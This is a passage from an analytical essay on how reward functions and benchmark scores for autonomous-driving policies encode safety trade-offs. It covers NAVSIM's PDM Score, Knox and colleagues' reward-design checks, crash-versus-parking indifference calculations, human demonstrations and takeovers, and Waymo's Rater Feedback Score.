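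The weight on time to collision is still 5, but the weights now add up to 16, up from 12. A near miss therefore lowers an otherwise perfect score by 31% instead of 42%, while the share for comfort has risen from 17% to 25%. This can happen without anyone deciding that near misses matter less. When an attribute is added to a weighted average, the effect of each existing attribute needs to be recalculated.

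The multiplied rules strongly affect scores on the second version's leaderboard. In a March 2026 snapshot, a planner called ZTRS made much less progress than NavFormer, Cao and colleagues' own baseline (66.6 against 83.8 on the original scenes). Its overall score was still higher (48.1 against 34.1), largely because it broke the multiplied rules less often.

However, multiplication makes training harder. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a reward that drops to zero at any such violation gives the policy a sparse signal and can make training unstable. If all the trajectories in a group score zero, the policy learns nothing from comparing them. A developer may then be tempted to soften a rule so that training can progress, which is the kind of change Knox and colleagues object to.

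The learning algorithm also affects the balance between the parts of the score. *NoRD* (2026) compared two algorithms that trained the same starting policy on the PDM Score. The policy scored 91.9 for avoiding collisions and 80.1 for progress with one algorithm, and 97.6 and 79.3 with the other.

### What an average over scenes allows

Multiplying a scene's score by zero for a collision prevents progress in that scene from making up for it. But the benchmark score is an average over thousands of scenes, so progress in other scenes can still make up for the collision.

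Kirby and colleagues' best system scored 94.6 on the first version of NAVSIM, and the human drivers scored 94.8. The humans had perfect scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Nearly all the points they lost were for progress, where they scored 87.5 because the rule-based planner would have driven farther. The system scored 91.6 for progress but 99.1 for collisions, which means it had an at-fault collision in at least a hundred of the about 12,000 test scenes.

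At these scores, driving about four percentage points farther in 50 to 60 scenes offsets hitting someone in one scene. The comparison favors the humans, because the designers removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, mainly to exclude faulty annotations. Even so, "near-human" misleadingly describes a system that reaches the human total by driving farther, despite crashing more.

Choosing what to measure progress against is another value judgement. Human drivers might have made less progress than the planner's estimate because they were slow, or because they saw a reason to hold back that the planner had no rule for.

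### What the NAVSIM designers excuse, and why

The first version of NAVSIM penalises the car for hitting something stationary, for hitting anything with its front, and for side collisions while it is in an intersection or across several lanes. It does not penalise other collisions, such as when another vehicle runs into the back of the car. Dauner and colleagues explain that the other road users only replay a recording. If the car brakes where the human driver didn't, the recorded vehicle behind will drive into it. A real driver would probably have slowed down, so it would be unfair to blame the car for the collision.

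But the exemption also covers braking that would cause a real crash. The designers acknowledge that it leaves little reason to monitor what is behind the car. They suspect this is why a system with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while systems with cameras all round or laser sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. A team that relied on the benchmark could conclude that rear cameras aren't worth the money.

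Dauner and colleagues put vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in one class of "vulnerable agents", and hitting any of them scores zero. Hitting a static object carries a softer penalty. They give no reason for treating a pedestrian like a car. Since zero is the lowest possible score, hitting a pedestrian couldn't score any lower than hitting a car. A policy that must hit either a van or a child gets the same reward for both, whatever the speed of impact.

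**Leaving the road to avoid harm.** The designers justify the zero for leaving the drivable area by citing traffic law and pedestrian safety. This makes sense for a car that cuts across a pavement, but a car that puts one wheel on an empty verge to avoid a child also scores zero, the same as if it had hit the child. Knocking over a traffic cone only halves the score, so a car that does that scores higher than one that uses the verge. CARLA is more lenient, leaving the off-road stretch out of the completed distance so that driving there neither gains nor loses points.

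The first version of the score has no penalty for running a red light. Dauner and colleagues tried one, but the traffic light labels were so unreliable that human drivers often appeared to run red lights when they hadn't. They also left out speed limits after finding that some of their extra measures had technical faults or made little difference. These omissions are understandable in a benchmark, but a team that uses the score as a reward inherits them, and has to add the missing rules or rely on what the policy learned from human driving.

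**Violations that the human driver also committed.** The extended score restores the traffic light rule with the help of a filter, which gives any system full marks on a component if the human driver in the recorded scene scored zero on it. Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising systems for bad labels, or for sensible manoeuvres such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. They warn that the filter may hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

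According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter covers every component except extended comfort, so it can remove the penalty even for a collision if the replay of the human drive registered one. It applies only to the original scenes, not to the synthetic variations that the second version adds to test whether a system can recover from errors. The same violation can therefore lower the score in a synthetic variation but not in the original scene.

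Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a more basic problem when they installed NAVSIM from its public instructions and ran 32 fixed diagnostic cases. A numerical fault that depended on the versions of the supporting software made the simulated drives go wrong, including the replays of the human drivers. The filter treated those failed replays as human violations and gave the systems under test credit for complying with the rules. Wei and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a score also report the software versions and how often the filter overwrote a penalty. They also suggest running a policy that cannot see other road users, to check that its score differs from that of a policy that can.

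Published results can be scored under different rules for which faults to excuse. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports both EPDMS*, which uses the filter before a correction, and EPDMS, which uses the corrected filter. An auditor comparing two systems should first check that both scores come from the same version of the metric.

### The cyclist on the narrow street

Suppose NAVSIM contained the scene with the cyclist and the double yellow lines. Suppose also that the rule-based planner would pass the cyclist, and that a car that stayed behind would travel half as far.

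Under the original PDMS, waiting scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12, or 0.79. Squeezing past with less than a metre to spare can score 1, because clearance isn't scored and the time-to-collision test covers only the area straight ahead. Crossing the lines to pass wide can also score 1, since the oncoming lane is part of the drivable area.

The extended score changes the order. Squeezing past the cyclist now scores highest, although it puts the cyclist in most danger, and overtaking in the oncoming lane scores lowest, although it gives the cyclist most room. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the thresholds for the distance driven in an oncoming lane within one second: less than 2 metres carries no penalty, 2 to 6 metres halves the score, and 6 metres or more reduces it to zero. A car that overtakes in the oncoming lane at 6 metres per second, about 13 mph, therefore scores zero. Waiting scores 13.5/16, and squeezing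 past scores at least 14/16, even if the car loses all its points for lane keeping.

The filter can reverse this. If the driver in the recording crossed the lines and scored zero for it, passing wide also scores at least 14/16. Whether the widest pass is the best or worst option therefore depends on what that one driver did.

### Whether the scores predict how a car will drive

A NAVSIM score comes from one fixed plan at a time. In closed-loop driving, the car's actions change what it sees next, and mistakes can build up. Arguing over the weights in NAVSIM scores would have little point if the scores didn't predict closed-loop performance.

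Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in a closed-loop simulator. A reduced form of the extended score explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage alternative. The reduced form left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, because the simulator didn't support them. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

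Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs 220 short routes in CARLA. They collected published results for 15 systems rather than running the systems themselves, and eight had complete scores on both benchmarks. Across those eight, the rank correlation between the PDM Score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Because the sample is so small, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. In a different set of seven systems, the distance between a planned trajectory and the human's had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop scores, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

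Among the separate parts of the score, progress predicted the closed-loop results best:

| NAVSIM component | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions. With so little variation, a correlation can't show that avoiding collisions matters less than progress.

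SafeDrive had the best scores of the eight systems for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which can lower a Bench2Drive score through timeouts and penalties for slow driving. Their own data give reasons to doubt this explanation. They say the protocol behind these eight results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Also, two of the systems that overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, made less progress on NAVSIM (82.3 and 81.8 against 84.3). Some of the gap could be noise, since the same system's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, but SafeDrive trailed those two by more than that.

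The explanation matters because Wang and colleagues recommend a slow-driving penalty for NAVSIM, which might well bring the two benchmarks closer together. But people also chose the formula for Bench2Drive's driving score, which multiplies completion by penalties such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. Two scores may agree because they both measure good driving or because they share the same value judgements. A slow-driving penalty would also add to the incentive against waiting behind a cyclist.

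There is some evidence that training on the score helps in closed-loop driving. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict the PDM Score and used its predictions as the reward for a driving policy, whose closed-loop driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4. This is a substantial improvement for one policy in simulation, and it suggests that policies trained on these rewards learn more than how to pass one particular test.

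### Research scores and production rewards

These formulas all come from research. Staff at NVIDIA, Bosch and Valeo's AI laboratory helped develop or study the benchmarks, so the ideas are familiar in industry. But this doesn't show that any car on the road was trained with the same weights. Companies mostly don't publish the rewards for their production systems. Those rewards may include passing distance, treat pedestrians separately or have exemptions that no benchmark has.

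An auditor with access to a company's reward can ask the same four questions about it, and should request both the formula and a count of how often each exemption applied during training. Without access, an auditor can only infer the company's priorities from how its cars behave.

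## Testing a reward function against judgements nearly everyone shares

People disagree about how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, but almost nobody thinks it should hit the cyclist to save time. A reward function that scores the collision higher than waiting is wrong by almost anyone's idea of safety. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for such mistakes. In the 2023 journal version, failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning to look more closely. An auditor can apply most of the checks before anyone trains a policy.

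The researchers applied the checks to 19 papers. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and some from respected venues on automated driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of these for close study. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe the field as it was then.

### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

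The first check is for unsafe reward shaping. A true reward measures outcomes that people care about, such as arriving without hitting anyone, whereas a shaping reward encourages habits such as staying in lane. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. One of those two rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a legal duty in some US states and only a habit elsewhere.

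Attributes that measure real outcomes can also conflict with safety. For example, a penalty for using fuel discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. But if the weights are right, avoiding a crash counts for far more than saving fuel, and the policy learns to accelerate. A shaping penalty, such as one for changing lanes, has no right weight, because nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake. A policy can therefore earn more shaping reward while driving worse. The designer may not notice, since shaping often speeds up learning.

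There is a safe way to do it, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and rewards only the change:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1; values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the car's distance in metres from the lane centre. A car that moves out one metre to pass a cyclist loses one point, then regains it when it moves back, however long the pass takes. An ordinary penalty of one point per metre, applied every tenth of a second, would deduct about 50 points over a five-second pass. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, for tasks with no fixed end, potential-based shaping never changes how a reward ranks two ways of driving that start from the same mix of situations.

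Eight of the ten papers studied closely used reward shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged it, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or offered any guarantee that it was safe. An auditor should ask for the true reward and the shaping reward as separate formulas, and for the trained policy's total under each.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For the preference-order check, the auditor picks two trajectories that people would rank in the same order and calculates the total reward for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They assumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. In one of the ten papers a collision appeared to be impossible, so they could test only nine. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, although one of those was for a racing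 game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards.

These five examples show how the totals compare:

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Hierarchical planner by Wang and others (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersection reward by Isele and others (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
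| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The journal article gives −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but that figure leaves out the effect of the car's speed. The published formula gives −2,342, which agrees with the article's later calculations.

In CIRL, a car driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so it makes up the penalty in less than two tenths of a second. The hierarchical planner's reward deducts points whenever the car is below its desired speed, so a car that sits still for the full six minutes loses far more points than one that crashes after 30 seconds.

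All five reward functions score a completed trip highest, so a policy that can finish safely has no incentive to crash. The fault matters when the policy can't finish safely, for example because an obstacle blocks the road or because it still drives badly.

To calculate the totals, Knox and colleagues assumed a route was 1 km long when they couldn't work out its length, assumed good driving up to the crash, and ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. They expected other assumptions to give the same overall result, which is plausible given the wide margins in most rows.

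The check also works on benchmark scores. The CARLA Leaderboard gives a parked car 0 and a car that hits a pedestrian and stops halfway along its route 25, although nearly everyone would judge the parked car better. A developer who used that score as a reward would be training the system to favour the worse outcome.

### Calculating the indifference point

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate a great many crashes. To find out how many, an auditor adds a third trajectory, the successful trip, and looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

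G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This is the indifference point. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route, so

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Take an invented reward for a 10 km trip, with 10 points per kilometre, a penalty of C points for a crash, and nothing for staying parked. A successful trip earns 100 points and a crash halfway earns 50 − C. Then

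0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C)

p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100

km per crash = ((C − 50)/100 + 0.5) × 10 = C/10

Driving breaks even with parking when the points earned between crashes equal the penalty for one crash. With C = 1,000, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once per 100 km. A designer who wants to allow no more than one crash per 500,000 km needs C = 5,000,000. The preference-order check requires only that C exceed 50. C = 51 would pass that check, but driving would then break even at one crash every 5.1 km, a rate at which the car would crash on about 99 trips out of 100.

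Of the nine reward functions in the survey, only LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward ranked staying parked above crashing. Under LeTS-Drive, driving and staying parked earn the same average reward when the car crashes once every 1.02 km. Under the intersection reward, they are equal at one crash every 0.11 km. Because the routes are very short, these rates amount to a crash on one trip in 26 for LeTS-Drive and one trip in six for the intersection reward.

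Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 to 17 by 37. Under the LeTS-Drive reward function, the strictest of the nine, deploying a car that crashes at 2,000 times that rate would still score higher than not deploying it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because police reports miss small bumps that a simulator counts, and a 40-metre drive through a crowd is riskier per kilometre than ordinary driving. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, and few people would accept a crash on one trip in 26 in any setting.

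The result also depends on how long the car can wait. The intersection reward deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so a parked car loses one point by the 20-second time limit. Where something blocks the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds and the parked car loses three points. If nothing else changes, the break-even rate rises from a crash on one trip in six to about one in three. With no limit, a car that waited 200 seconds would lose as many points as it would in a collision.

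NAVSIM's original score passes the preference-order check because an at-fault collision with a road user scores zero and a safe car that doesn't move scores 7/12. A perfect drive scores 1, so the indifference point is p = 7/12. If the score were used as a reward, a car would earn the same total over twelve scenes by safely standing still in all of them as by driving perfectly in seven and causing a collision with a road user in the other five.

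### The other five checks

The remaining checks need less arithmetic:

- Learnable loopholes: if a trained car does something undesirable, such as circling to collect progress points repeatedly, score that drive against a copy with only the bad behaviour removed, and see which earns more.
- Missing attributes: compare the formula with a list of outcomes that matter, as Knox and colleagues did when they found at least one missing from each of the ten reward functions.
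- Redundant attributes: look for outcomes that the formula counts twice, such as damage to the car when there are penalties for both collisions and repair costs.
- Trial-and-error design: ask whether the designers changed the true reward just to get better results from a struggling policy.
- Incomplete description: make sure the documentation gives the reward, the events that end a drive, the discount factor and the length of a time step.

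### Whether a heavy penalty stops the car from moving

An obvious objection to a 5,000,000-point penalty for crashing is that the car would never leave its parking space. It crashes often early in training, so it would earn the most reward by staying parked, and would never get the experience it needs to improve.

*DriveMind* (2025) compared several reward designs and found that policies trained only on penalties ended up driving at close to zero speed. That is an extreme case, because without any reward for progress even a perfect driver has no reason to set off. Another design, which rewarded smooth driving and had large safety penalties, often made the driving too cautious.

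Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. If a car crashes every few kilometres, leaving it parked is the right decision, just as people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. A penalty light enough to keep an unskilled policy moving would be too light for a skilled one. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well enough, or using temporary shaping, in which the designer sets the true penalty once, begins training with a smaller one, and raises the training penalty to the true value as the driving improves.

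I find this a convincing account of what the true reward should be. It is also more practical for systems that learn by imitation first, since they don't start as beginners. But crashes become very rare as the car improves. Suppose it crashes once per 500,000 km and trains on batches of a thousand 10 km trips. Only about one batch in 50 will contain a crash, and the penalty will outweigh everything else in that batch. In 2023, Knox and colleagues still left it to future work to show that systems can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

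### What has changed since the survey

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found several of the same weaknesses in a newer set of papers. Many reward functions gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a slow bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most added their terms together, with or without weights, and none adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

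Shaping is also still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA and still lists infrequent rewards, the usual reason for adding shaping, among the field's persistent problems. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes points for speed and a penalty for leaving the lane centre, so a car parked in the middle of its lane earns zero. The reward therefore passes the preference-order check only if the crash penalty is larger than everything the car has earned by the time it crashes.

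Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tried to fix rewards that favour crashing over waiting. They added a risk term, a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles or obstacles, so the policy is penalised before any collision. They also penalised faster collisions more heavily and removed the penalty for running out of time. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, the share of drives ending in a collision fell from 35.5% without the risk term to 19.6% with it in the lightest traffic, and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. However, the share ending off the road rose from almost none to between 7% and 13%.

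The published weights show that this reward would still fail the indifference check. A well-centred arrival earns 50 points, and a collision loses 25 to 50, depending on speed. If only these points count and a parked car scores zero, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when between half and two thirds of trips end in a crash, depending on collision speed. The reward also deducts 0.125 points per step from a stationary car for not keeping to the desired speed, so waiting 200 steps loses as many points as the mildest collision. The team had kept the weight on progress high because they worried that the car would otherwise learn to stand still.

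Researchers have also started to automate the checks. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues had objected that people have to apply them by hand, and that finding every loophole this way is impractical in something as complex as driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search the states that a simplified model of the car and its reward can reach. A designer still has to write the rules, for example that progress can never make up for a loss of safety, but the software then looks for cases that break them before training begins.

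The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns the preference-order check into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested it with 11 practitioners, using the same hungry-and-thirsty creature as Booth and colleagues. Access to the coefficient raised participants' success rate by 41% when they chose reward functions that would train well. But in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used an AI model's preferences about a racing game, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict preferences between trained policies clearly better than chance.

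The test can also miss excessive risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example in which a safe drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Someone who prefers a safe drive to a parked car, and a parked car to a crash, agrees with the reward completely, so the coefficient is 1. But the reward favours driving over staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To detect this, the comparisons have to include risky options, such as a car that crashes on one trip in ten against one that stays parked.

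AI models can now write reward functions, but a person still has to decide what counts as a good result. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) describes a system that generates reward code for driving and judges it by the share of tasks the trained car completes. That measure gives a crash the same score as never setting off, so it also fails the preference-order check.

### Where people stop agreeing

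The checks work because almost nobody defends the results they rule out. They can't help with choices on which reasonable people disagree. Suppose that on one drive the car passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, and on another it waits 40 seconds for a wider gap. If the passenger prefers the first drive and the cyclist prefers the second, there is no shared ranking to test the reward function against.

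The check for missing attributes has a similar limit, because it depends on who writes the list. But adding every suggested attribute to the reward isn't a good solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can obscure the main task. Someone therefore has to decide which concerns to leave out.

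Calculating an indifference point doesn't settle what crash rate is acceptable. Knox and colleagues offered their figures for human drivers only as very rough bounds on what American society accepts. Society lets 16-year-olds drive partly because they have to learn somehow, which is a weak argument for letting a company's whole fleet crash as often as they do.

Putting a price on risk doesn't settle how many deaths a reward function should tolerate. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only cost, driving breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. At $2 per kilometre, it breaks even at one per 5.8 million km. The reward would tolerate twice as many deaths per kilometre because passengers would pay more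 for the ride, even if the people killed were cyclists.

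## Checking what human drivers and raters teach the system

A designer who would rather not specify how bad a close pass is can let people show the system how to drive. The system then learns this from whoever drives the recorded miles, takes over during tests or rates the trajectories. Most of these people won't know that they are setting the standard. An auditor needs to examine them and their instructions as closely as a written penalty formula.

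### Demonstrations: whose driving, and where

An auditor should start by finding out who was driving. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the drivers recorded in NAVSIM as experts because they were trained operators. Training probably makes their driving more consistent, but it also means that somebody told them how to drive, so the audit should cover those instructions.

Sometimes the recorded driver is another machine. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's open dataset of 4,021 short clips of unusual situations, recorded during both autonomous and manual driving. A policy that imitates those clips will partly copy an earlier driving system, including its designers' decisions about safety.

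Where the driving was recorded also matters, because traffic law and habits vary by place. Three cities supply most of the clips in Waymo's dataset, but the dataset replaces city names with letters for confidentiality. An outside auditor therefore can't compare the driving with the local law.

Even trained drivers do things that other people consider wrong. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, searched more than 300,000 clips for human driving that scored badly under NAVSIM-style rules and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. They cut 10,732 labelled segments into 33,577 two-second windows, and 15.3% of these counted as failures. In one example the driver runs a red light, and in another the car creeps too close to pedestrians while turning right. Because the search targeted low-scoring driving, 15.3% is not an error rate for human drivers in general.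 But a policy trained to imitate those clips would learn the bad driving as readily as the good.

The annotators accepted the driving in the other windows, although it had scored badly under the rules. In one, the driver crosses a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. A developer who deletes every illegal drive from the training data would lose this example, along with drives in which someone crossed the line to give a cyclist more room. Keeping every illegal drive would teach the policy to cross lines for worse reasons. The developer needs to sort the drives by why the driver broke the law, which takes more work than running an automatic filter.

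### When most drivers break the law

If many drivers break a rule, a car trained to imitate them can learn to break it routinely. Suppose that 60% of recorded drivers roll through a quiet stop sign at 5 mph and 40% stop. A policy trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average speed, 3 mph, and one trained to minimise absolute error does best by predicting the median, 5 mph, so neither stops the car. A policy that predicts several trajectories with probabilities can represent both habits, but if the car always follows the most probable one, it will roll through every time.

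Tesla's developers deliberately programmed the rolling-stop feature that the company recalled in 2022. A programmed feature is fairly easy to find and switch off. If a policy instead learns rolling stops from demonstrations, the developer has no single line of code to delete and may notice the behavior only by measuring the car's lowest speed at stop signs.

Tesla also offers driving-style profiles, which let the driver choose how assertively the car behaves. A developer who trains such profiles on demonstrations has to decide which drivers count as assertive and which of their illegal habits to leave out.

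Some developers may want a car to adapt to the driving culture of each new city. One way to learn local priorities is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that scores the recorded drives higher than the alternatives the drivers could have chosen. As an invented example, suppose each second of waiting carries a penalty of one point. If drivers in one city overtake a cyclist with a metre of space rather than wait 20 seconds, the method infers that the penalty for that pass is below 20 points. If drivers in another city choose to wait, it infers a penalty above 20.

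An auditor can compare these inferred priorities between cities, which is harder with ordinary imitation because it leaves them implicit in the policy. But the recordings don't show why people drive as they do. Narrower streets, weaker policing or a tendency to misjudge gaps could all look like less concern for cyclists. Several reward functions can usually explain the same drives, so the result also depends on the developer's assumptions. And the method recovers the priorities of local drivers, which may differ a lot from those of local cyclists.

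The most useful check on any set of demonstrations is to measure the drivers' behaviour directly. An auditor can plot passing distances, lowest speeds at stop signs and how often drivers yield at crossings, separately for each place and group of drivers. The bicycle measurements described earlier revealed frequent close passes in this way.

### Takeovers: what a safety driver tolerates

When developers turn a safety driver's takeovers into preferences, they treat the human's driving as better than what the policy was doing. The signal depends heavily on how much the safety driver will tolerate.

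Suppose a policy passes 100 cyclists, leaving between 0.8 and 1.5 metres in 30 of the passes and more in the rest. A safety driver who intervenes whenever the gap falls below 1.5 metres produces 30 corrections that teach the policy to leave more room, while one who intervenes only below 0.8 metres produces none. In the second case, if the developer treats uninterrupted driving as acceptable, the policy also learns from the 30 close passes as if the driver had approved them.

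Safety drivers' instructions, like their temperament, can affect how often they intervene. A company that tells drivers to let the car recover on its own whenever possible will collect fewer corrections than one that tells them to intervene at the first doubt. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a wrong turn or the end of a shift. Unless someone records the reason, a takeover by a driver impatient with a cyclist looks the same as one that protected the cyclist.

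An auditor could compare takeover rates for different safety drivers on the same routes to see how much the rate depends on the driver. The auditor should also replay drives in which nobody intervened and look for close passes of cyclists, since a cyclist has no way to take over.

### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Ratings let people compare ways of driving without anyone having to try them on a road. Waymo's dataset is a good case because Xu and colleagues published its rating procedure in some detail.

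Before any rater sees a trajectory, software searches Waymo's driving logs for unusual events, using written criteria and an AI model, and people discard the clips that aren't unusual enough. In one test on 6.4 million miles of driving, the software kept about 0.1% and the people kept roughly a third of that. The cyclist category covers cyclists losing control nearby and interactions with a group of cyclists. An ordinary close pass of one cyclist could enter under another category, such as overtaking on a narrow road. But if close passes are common, a dataset of rare events is a poor place to collect raters' opinions about them.

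The labelling has three steps:

1. A labeller watches the clip, decides what the right driving decision would be, and picks the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has already begun to respond. The labeller also writes down the reason for choosing it.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by features such as speed and lane changes, and passes on a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The labeller chooses three, at least one of which must be good driving.
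3. Trained raters score the three trajectories from 0 to 10.

These steps limit what a rater can express. If no generated trajectory leaves the cyclist two metres of space, raters can't choose one that does. Raters can also move through the clip to see how each trajectory fits with what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it could make a risky trajectory look safe because the recorded cyclist happened not to swerve.

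Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking traffic law, including rules on emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
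| Efficiency | Unnecessary lane changes, hesitation or overreaction to distant road users | 1 |

A trajectory whose only fault is a near miss therefore scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, so the cautious trajectory can fall below 8, but the written rules don't allow this for the near miss. Even a trajectory that ends in a collision loses only 2 points if the rater finds nothing else wrong, although raters will often find a late reaction or a legal fault as well.

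Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a trajectory that is "safe and feasible". A trajectory with one safety fault and one legal fault can still score 6. If a rater deducts once for each criterion and uses no discretion, the lowest possible score is 2. Many of the worst trajectories scored below 6, so the raters either found several faults in them or used their discretion freely.

None of the five criteria covers how the manoeuvre feels to someone outside the car. A rater could count a frightening pass as an "unsafe condition", but the criteria for needless braking and inefficiency explicitly penalise caution. Song and colleagues complained that Waymo's score had no public rubric, so nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. The published deductions partly address this, but some are discretionary, so it is still hard to work out the reason for a particular score.

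### From three ratings to the Rater Feedback Score

A policy will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a rule for scoring what it does produce. The Rater Feedback Score compares the policy's trajectory with each rated one, three and five seconds ahead. With s for the rating, the comparison gives

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by its tolerance and the lengthways error divided by its tolerance. A trajectory within both tolerances gets the full rating. Beyond them the score falls quickly. A trajectory 20% outside the tolerance of a path rated 10 gets 6.3, and one 40% outside gets about 4. At each of the two times, the policy receives the best of its three scores. The final score is the average of the two results, raised to 4 if it is lower.

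The tolerances grow with the speed at which the rated trajectory starts:

| Starting speed | Sideways, at 3 s | Lengthways, at 3 s | Sideways, at 5 s | Lengthways, at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s (3 mph) | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 6 m/s (13 mph) | 0.74 m | 2.96 m | 1.33 m | 5.33 m |
| 11 m/s (25 mph) or more | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Suppose the raters give 10 to a trajectory that, five seconds ahead, passes a cyclist at 25 mph with 1.8 metres to spare. A policy whose trajectory is 1.8 metres closer at that moment would touch the cyclist and still get full marks for that moment, because the score has no separate collision test. At 13 mph, a policy could get full marks while leaving a gap of 17 centimetres where the raters' trajectory left 1.5 metres.

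Giving a close pass a low score doesn't solve this, because the policy receives the best of its three scores. It could follow a trajectory that the raters scored 5 and still get 10 if it stayed within tolerance of a wider pass that they scored 10.

Some tolerance is necessary, because careful drivers take slightly different lines and three trajectories can't cover them all. But Xu and colleagues took the basic tolerance distances from an earlier Waymo dataset designed mainly for predicting how road users will move. An error of 1.8 metres may be small for a five-second prediction, but it could be a cyclist's entire safety margin.

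The minimum of 4 also hides differences among bad trajectories. A policy that copies a trajectory rated 2 gets the same score as one that turns right when every rated trajectory turns left. This affects how much risk the score tolerates. If a scene can be read in two ways, a cautious plan might score 8 under either reading, while a bold plan scores 10 under one and 4 under the other. The bold plan has the higher average when its reading is correct more than two times in three, so a policy trained on the score would favour it even if that reading were wrong 30% of the time.

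Ratings do have an advantage over the benchmark formulas. A human rater can excuse a car for leaving the road to avoid a child, which the NAVSIM formula doesn't allow. Raters can also judge scenes with things that rules struggle to measure, such as a flock of birds. Xu and colleagues designed the score partly for these cases.

The researchers' own test shows that the score agrees with engineers' expectations. It rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on unusual scenes, then more cameras, then several attempts per scene. This small increase doesn't show that higher-scoring cars crash less or that people outside them would feel safer.

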